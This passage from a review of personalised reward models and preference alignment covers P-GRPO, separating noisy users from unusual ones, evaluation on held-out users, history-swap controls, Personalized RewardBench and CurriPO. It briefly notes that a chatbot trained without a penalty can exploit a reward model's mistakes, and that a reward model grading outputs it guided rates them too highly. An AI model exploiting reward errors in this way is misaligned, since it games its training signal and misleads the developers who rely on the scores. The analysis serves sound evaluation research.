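| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| True rewards known | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

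Shared features helped most when the minority was small. On the mathematics problems, separate models did better than shared features once the minority supplied 15 per cent of the data, presumably because they then had enough comparisons to capture its distinctive preferences. The separate models' scores also fell as the minority's share rose from 1 to 5 per cent, which suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs.

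The majority often benefited as well. When the minority made up 1 per cent of the data, the majority's average score rose from 0.45 to 0.69 on film reviews and from 0.41 to 0.60 on mathematics. On general dialogue, however, the majority's score fell from −0.12 to −0.33, while the minority's rose from −0.04 to 0.02. The experimenters defined all these preferences with formulas that share a component, so the tests favour a method that looks for one.

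### Keeping the advantage when training the chatbot

A chatbot can serve minority users badly even when its reward model predicts their choices well, because the chatbot is trained in a separate step. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for that step, the chatbot writes several responses to a prompt and a reward function scores them. GRPO subtracts the set's average score from each response's score, divides the result by the set's standard deviation, and makes responses that scored above the average more likely.

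Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that this favours the commonest preferences. Their version, P-GRPO, compares each reward with all earlier rewards for users with similar preferences:

advantage = (reward − group's past average) / group's past standard deviation

Suppose past rewards average 0.8 for the majority and 0.3 for a minority that is harder to please, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A response to a minority user that scores 0.4 gets an advantage of 1 when it is normalized with the minority's mean and standard deviation. With the majority's, it would get −4, and training would discourage it.

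However, standard GRPO, as Wang and colleagues define it, does not compare that response with the majority's rewards either, because every response in a set is for the same user. The methods differ more clearly when all the responses in a set are good by the group's usual standard. If three such responses for this user score 0.40, 0.42 and 0.44, GRPO gives them advantages of −1, 0 and 1, so it discourages the first. P-GRPO gives them 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4.

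Wang and colleagues tested both methods on predicting which of four films a MovieLens user would watch next. P-GRPO was right 65.8 per cent of the time and GRPO 63.8 per cent. Ten preference groups worked better than one, and assigning users to ten groups at random brought no gain, so the benefit depends on grouping people sensibly. These results are averages over all users and don't show whether the rarest groups gained most. On two other datasets, a language model judged P-GRPO's text better in every group, but in one dataset the groups were star ratings for books rather than people with similar tastes.

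P-GRPO requires group labels during training and assumes that people stay in the same group. It also gives every group's rewards the same spread. If a small group's rewards vary only because its reward function is inaccurate, P-GRPO enlarges those errors until they influence the chatbot as much as another group's real preferences do.

### Telling an unusual user from a noisy record

Every remedy that reacts to unusual data can also react to noise, especially shortly after sign-up, when users have few observations. When a capped estimator assigns users in the 90 to 10 population a minority preference after one observation, about two thirds of those users belong to the majority and have a misleading record. The share falls to 22 per cent after five observations and 7 per cent after nine.

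A method that emphasises users with high losses, such as the hard-user objective in Meta Reward Modeling, will mistakenly keep emphasising a user who chooses at random. That user's expected average loss cannot fall below 0.69, the loss from predicting every choice at 50 per cent, whatever the model learns. By contrast, an unusual but consistent user's loss falls once the model has learned their preference.

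*PAFO*'s definition of a minority has the same weakness. On average, other users would agree with half the choices of a user who chooses at random. If most users agree with one another, that is low enough to place the random user in the minority, and PAFO would then train a specialist partly on noise.

Worst-group objectives can go wrong in a similar way. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal chatbot would give the most varied responses. When people choose carelessly, the fitted scores differ little between responses, so a chatbot trained on them favours no response strongly and its responses vary more. Optimising for the worst-off group may therefore mean reducing everyone else's rewards to satisfy the group that chose most carelessly.

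Having users repeat a few comparisons is the most direct way to distinguish unusual preferences from noise. If that is impossible, the developer can fit each apparently unusual user's weights to half of their record and check whether those weights predict the other half better than the population average does. With ten test comparisons, one user's accuracy has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so this check is too imprecise to reveal much about individuals. But the developer can combine the results for all the apparently unusual users to see whether enough of them have real differences to justify giving the group more weight.

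## Testing the estimates on new users

Because a method can fit its training users much better than newcomers, as PReF did, a good test imitates the arrival of new users:

1. Divide people, not comparisons, into training users and test users, and keep test users' comparisons out of the shared parts of the model.
2. Split each test user's record into adaptation examples and test comparisons, with all the pairs from one conversation on the same side.
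3. Predict the test comparisons with the individual estimates and with one shared model that uses the same embeddings but no personal information.
4. Repeat the predictions after swapping adaptation examples between users.
5. Report accuracy by record length and by distance from the majority, as well as overall.
6. Ask people to judge the responses that the estimates lead to.

A general safety test belongs here too, since training on preferences can lower a model's safety scores.

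### Separating training users from test users

Reward models can memorise traits of the people who supplied their training data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model on 25 subsets of the data, split by user, and compared its predictions on pairs it had trained on with its predictions on pairs it had not. In Community, a dataset similar to PRISM, accuracy fell sharply on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users discussed the same topics as everyone else, but almost all had joined in a separate recruitment wave. If the same person's comparisons appear in both the training and test sets, this kind of memorisation raises the test score but does not help predict a new user's preferences.

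Splitting the data by user does not remove every shortcut. In PRISM, the strongest influence on the reward models' predictions was which language model had written each response. The same 21 language models wrote responses for training and test users, so a reward model that detects a popular language model's style can score well on users it has no data on. A pooled model has the same advantage, so the difference between the two models' scores is more informative than either score alone.

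Shenfeld and colleagues split their data into four parts to separate new users from new prompts. The first part trains the model, and the second tests the same users on new prompts. The third is used to fit new users' weights from their choices on the training prompts, and the fourth tests those users on new prompts. Since the second and fourth parts both use new prompts, a gap in accuracy between them comes mainly from the change of users. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so the original PRISM records cannot be split this way.

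Ryan and colleagues balanced their training, validation and test groups by record length, so each has people with short and long records. Distance from the majority is harder to measure when users judge different pairs. A rough measure is how often the shared model wrongly predicts a user's adaptation examples. If the test comparisons were used instead, the same unlucky choices would both place a user far from the majority and lower their score. The shared model also makes more errors on inconsistent users, so some repeated comparisons are still needed to tell them apart from users with unusual preferences.

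The shared model can be hard to beat. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, trained on 1,232 PRISM users and tested on 139 others. One shared model was right in 77.9 per cent of cases, while the personalised methods ranged from 52.8 to 74.3 per cent. The published averages are all consistent with three runs on 139 test pairs, one per user. If that was the test, each average has a standard error of about 4 points, so the shared model's lead over the best personalised method is uncertain, though its lead over most of the others is too large to dismiss.

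### Swapping users' histories

If a model uses what is distinctive about a person, giving it someone else's adaptation examples should make its predictions worse. If accuracy does not fall, the model is not using personal information, even if having examples made its predictions much better.

A fall is harder to interpret because swapping histories also changes their topics, as Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*. They tested a language model that sorts news articles into 15 categories, using six earlier articles from the same user as the history.

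| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and text | 78.4% |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, in a model trained with histories | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

The random swap lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but this is weaker evidence of personalisation than it looks, because the category labels of the earlier articles alone reproduced 86 per cent of that gap. Using the user's own history instead of the matched articles raised accuracy by only 0.9 points.

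The two rows without a history show why the shared model must be trained separately. Removing the history from a model that had learned to rely on it lowered its score by 4.8 points. With the history, that model scored 2.3 points higher than a model trained to work without one.

Most of those results come from people whose histories were also in the training data. When Romanova and colleagues held some users out, the advantage of a user's own history over a similar user's was 3.2 points for seen users and 0.65 for unseen ones (95 per cent interval −1.1 to 2.2). Swapping in a random user's history still lowered scores for unseen users by 7.9 points, so a developer who ran only that test would have concluded that the model had learned a great deal about them.

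In a smaller experiment on tagging films, accuracy for unseen users was 50.0 per cent with their own history, 50.1 with a similar user's, 49.6 with a random user's and 45.1 with none. A random user's history helped almost as much as the user's own. The experiment used a single training run and did not include a model trained without histories.

The problem of topics in sorting articles also arises when predicting preferences from comparisons, especially when a model reads the examples as text. The best donor is someone who judged the same pairs, because then only the choices differ. Without shared pairs, a developer can choose donors who asked about similar subjects. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses a series of such controls, from replacing one record with another user's record of similar content to swapping the whole profile.

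Reversing the user's own choices also keeps the topics fixed, and it can reveal an encoder that does not use its examples. It is too harsh as a test of personalisation because it also reverses the preferences that nearly everyone shares, so accuracy could fall even if the model had learned nothing specific to the user.

The evaluator of a personalised response may need the same control. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator who could not see the user's profile preferred the response written without the profile 62.5 per cent of the time. That share fell by 7.7 points, to 54.8 per cent, when the evaluator saw the profile. Scrambling the profile removed 57 per cent of this shift, so about 3 points remained even when the profile did not match the user.

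### Why the worst scores look so bad

Developers who worry about minority users often report accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users. When test records are short, this figure mostly measures bad luck. If a model's true accuracy is 65 per cent for every user, and each user has ten independent test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth will still average about 37 per cent and the highest-scoring tenth about 90 per cent.

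| Test comparisons per user | Average score of the worst tenth, if true accuracy is 65% for all |
|---|---|
| 5 | 28% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 20 | 46% |
| 50 | 53% |

With ten comparisons each, the worst fifth would average 44 per cent and the worst half 53, almost exactly the figures that Cai and colleagues report for Meta Reward Modeling on PRISM. Their scores alone are therefore no evidence that the model serves some people better than others, but they don't prove that it serves everyone equally, because the paper does not say how many test pairs each person had.

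Test records in PRISM studies are short enough for this to matter. Verhoeven and colleagues count 57,900 pairs from 1,400 users, or about 41 each, before the pairs are divided into adaptation and test sets. *Drift* (2025) reports a maximum of 50 instances per user. Cai and colleagues had about three dialogues per user for testing, which would be about 22 pairs at PRISM's average of 7.2 per conversation. Rezk and colleagues' figures imply a single test pair per user, which is useless for ranking users.

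Even these counts overstate the evidence when pairs share ratings, as in Zhang and colleagues' test of P-GenRM. If a model ranks four responses at random, its score on the six possible pairs varies as much as a score on about 4.2 independent pairs.

#### Correcting for luck

The developer can estimate how much of the spread is luck by simulating users who have the same numbers of test comparisons as the real ones but all share one true accuracy. If the worst tenth of simulated users scores as badly as the real worst tenth, there is no evidence that the model is less accurate for some users. When several comparisons come from one conversation, the simulation has to preserve the dependence between them.

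The developer can also estimate how much true accuracy varies, in the same way as t² in the hierarchical model. If V is the variance of users' scores, p is their average and each user has n independent test comparisons, the variance of true accuracy is

(V − p(1 − p)/n) / (1 − 1/n)

If users' scores average 65 per cent over ten comparisons each, luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 15 points. If the observed standard deviation is 18 points, the standard deviation of users' true averages is about 10. Assuming a roughly normal distribution, the worst-served tenth of users would then have a true average of about 47 per cent, while the lowest tenth of observed scores would average about 33 per cent.

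The developer can also use half of the test comparisons to find the worst-scoring users and the other half to measure their accuracy. If everyone's true accuracy is 65 per cent, the selected users will average 65 per cent on the second half, but if some users are badly served, their scores will stay low. The second-half average slightly understates the problem, since some of the selected users were merely unlucky in the first half. To compare two methods, the developer should choose the users once, without using the test comparisons, and test both methods on the same people.

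Luck can also make a benefit look concentrated in a few users. In the news experiment, a tenth of users accounted for 51 per cent of the total effect of swapping histories at random. This is weak evidence that personal histories matter only to a small minority, because each user had only about five test articles. When Romanova and colleagues shuffled results between users to remove individual differences, the effect was almost as concentrated. The spread between users was slightly larger than in the shuffled data, so some real differences may exist, but five articles are too few to identify who benefits.

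### What Personalized RewardBench measures

*Personalized RewardBench*, from April 2026, tries to isolate individual preference by constructing the pairs of responses used in the test. Its 2,830 questions come from LaMP-QA, a collection of people's questions with an account of what each person wanted from an answer. Each question has a rubric, a list of criteria based on that account. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response meant to satisfy the rubric and another meant to fail it, and the first always counts as preferred.

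Five annotators divided the 5,660 responses among themselves and scored each from 1 to 5. They sent back 156 pairs for rewriting in the first round and 26 in the second, and a final checker approved the results. For meeting the user's criteria, the preferred responses averaged 4.84 to 4.93, depending on the subject, and the rejected ones averaged 1.44 to 1.49.

The rejected responses also scored well on general quality, but their helpfulness ratings averaged 4.30 to 4.55, compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the preferred responses. A reward model with no information about the user could use this difference to predict which response was preferred. Simple classifiers given only function words, or features such as length and punctuation, identified the preferred response 61 to 65 per cent of the time. Rewriting every response in different words changed six reward models' accuracy by at most 2.1 points,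 so the models do not seem to depend heavily on exact phrasing.

Gemini 3 Flash had the best score, 75.94 per cent on lifestyle questions, and averaged 74.8 per cent over all the questions. Depending on the subject, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 67 and 74 per cent and GPT-5.1 between 65 and 71. Newer models have since replaced all three. None of them was given the user's profile in this test, so the scores measure general judgment rather than personalisation. The creators attribute the better-than-chance results to criteria that almost any reader would share.

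Adding the profile to the prompt generally lowered accuracy. The researchers then trained a separate model to predict the user's criteria from the profile. Giving those predictions to the reward models restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original score.

The ranking of methods changed with the model that produced the embeddings. VPL and GPO beat complete pooling in the earlier comparison, which used embeddings from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. With embeddings from a three-billion-parameter model, again without profiles, GPO trailed complete pooling by 6.5 points and VPL trailed it by 15.5. A developer should therefore repeat the comparison on more than one set of embeddings before crediting a method with an improvement.

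The benchmark's main limitation is that it tests each user on only one question, so it cannot show whether a method works well for the same person across questions or which people it repeatedly fails. The histories contain users' earlier questions but not choices between responses, so the benchmark also cannot show how accuracy improves as a user makes more comparisons.

### From better predictions to better responses

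More accurate predictions from a reward model are useful only if they improve the responses a chatbot writes with the model's help, because users see the responses and never the predictions.

*Personalized RewardBench* checked this with six reward models. Each picked the best of 16 responses from a small language model and, separately, provided the reward for training that model. A larger language model then graded the responses against the users' criteria. The reward models' ranking on the benchmark correlated with the ranking of the responses at 0.26 for picking and 0.37 for training, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The paper describes these correlations as strong, and they are higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but with six models they are too weak to distinguish from chance.

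Of the six reward models, InternLM2 with 1.8 billion parameters was the least accurate on the benchmark, at about 55 per cent, yet it led to the second-best responses both times. Training with two of the others made the responses worse. The training had no penalty for moving away from the original model, which makes a reward model's mistakes easier to exploit.

Rezk and colleagues studied reward-guided decoding, in which a reward model influences each word as the chatbot writes. This avoids training a separate chatbot for each user, which they consider too expensive. However, the reward model has to score unfinished responses, and it is usually trained on complete ones.

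They first measured how often the combined score used for writing favours the response a user preferred. On Reddit TL;DR, reward models' accuracy correlated only weakly with this measure, with rank correlations of 0.08 to 0.31. LoRe was an exception, as it predicted 82.6 per cent of choices correctly and its combined score favoured the preferred response 81 per cent of the time.

Next they built Pref-LaMP, a dataset of researchers' abstracts and paper titles, to compare generated titles with real ones. The table gives results for a chatbot with seven billion parameters. ROUGE-1 measures how many words two texts share.

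| Method | Reward model accuracy | ROUGE-1 with the real title |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 45.5 |
| One shared reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| Similar examples in the prompt, no reward model | – | 48.9 |

The shared model was 19 points more accurate than LoRe, but the titles generated with each were equally close to the real ones. Only VPL did clearly worse, and its results varied widely between runs. Putting similar examples in the prompt worked best for this chatbot. With the smallest chatbot, which has half a billion parameters, that method did slightly worse than guidance by the shared model or LoRe.

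Pref-LaMP is a weak test of personal taste. The rejected title comes from a similar paper by someone else, so a reward model can often pick the right one by checking which title fits the abstract. That would explain why a model with no information about the user reached 85 per cent. The chatbot already reads the abstract when it writes, so a reward model that mainly checks the fit has little to add. The result may differ for preferences about tone or length.

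The experiment also shows why a reward model should not grade responses it helped to write. The shared model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9 per cent of the time, although their overlap with the real titles had risen by only half a point. A fairer test would show new users responses based on their own estimate, another user's estimate and the shared model, without telling them which is which.

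### Users whose preferences are hard to train for

An accurate reward model can also fail because training never produces the behaviour it rewards. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, study this with simulated robots and scripted users who each want the robot to move in a particular way, such as at a certain speed. Every user's reward model predicted at least 90 per cent of held-out choices correctly.

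Standard training started from the same untrained robot for each user. With 12 users who wanted different running speeds, average satisfaction was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the worst-served user's was 0.02. For a user who wanted a speed of 5, satisfaction stayed at 0.001 even after almost three times the usual training. These scores are based on the user's true preference over repeated runs, so luck affects them much less than it affects accuracy on ten comparisons.

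A reward model can rank pairs correctly and still be a poor guide for training. If nothing the untrained robot tries comes close to what the user wants, all its attempts get similar scores, which don't clearly indicate how its behavior should change.

Kim and Choi's method, CurriPO, pools users at this stage. It trains the robot for one user, saves the result, and checks how well each saved version suits the remaining users. It then considers the users whom at least one version already suits moderately well, picks the one with the lowest score, and continues training from the version that suits that user best. For example, a robot that has learned to run at speed 3 can be the starting point for a user who wants speed 4. At the end, each user gets the saved version that their own reward model scores highest.

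This raised average satisfaction among the 12 users to 0.51 and the worst-served user's to 0.35. Satisfaction for the user who wanted a speed of 5 reached 0.45, compared with 0.13 when CurriPO trained for the intermediate users in random order. With 100 users, it took 1.6 hours instead of 22.

A similar problem could arise with language models, which Kim and Choi did not test. Suppose a user wants a style that a chatbot produces once in 10,000 responses. If training generates eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, that style will probably appear once or not at all, so the reward model will have almost nothing to reinforce.

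A developer can distinguish this problem from a bad estimate by scoring the chatbot's responses with the user's own reward model before and after training. If the score hardly rises, training has not found responses that score highly, and a different starting point may help. If the score rises but the user likes the responses no better, the reward model is probably a bad estimate of that user's preferences.
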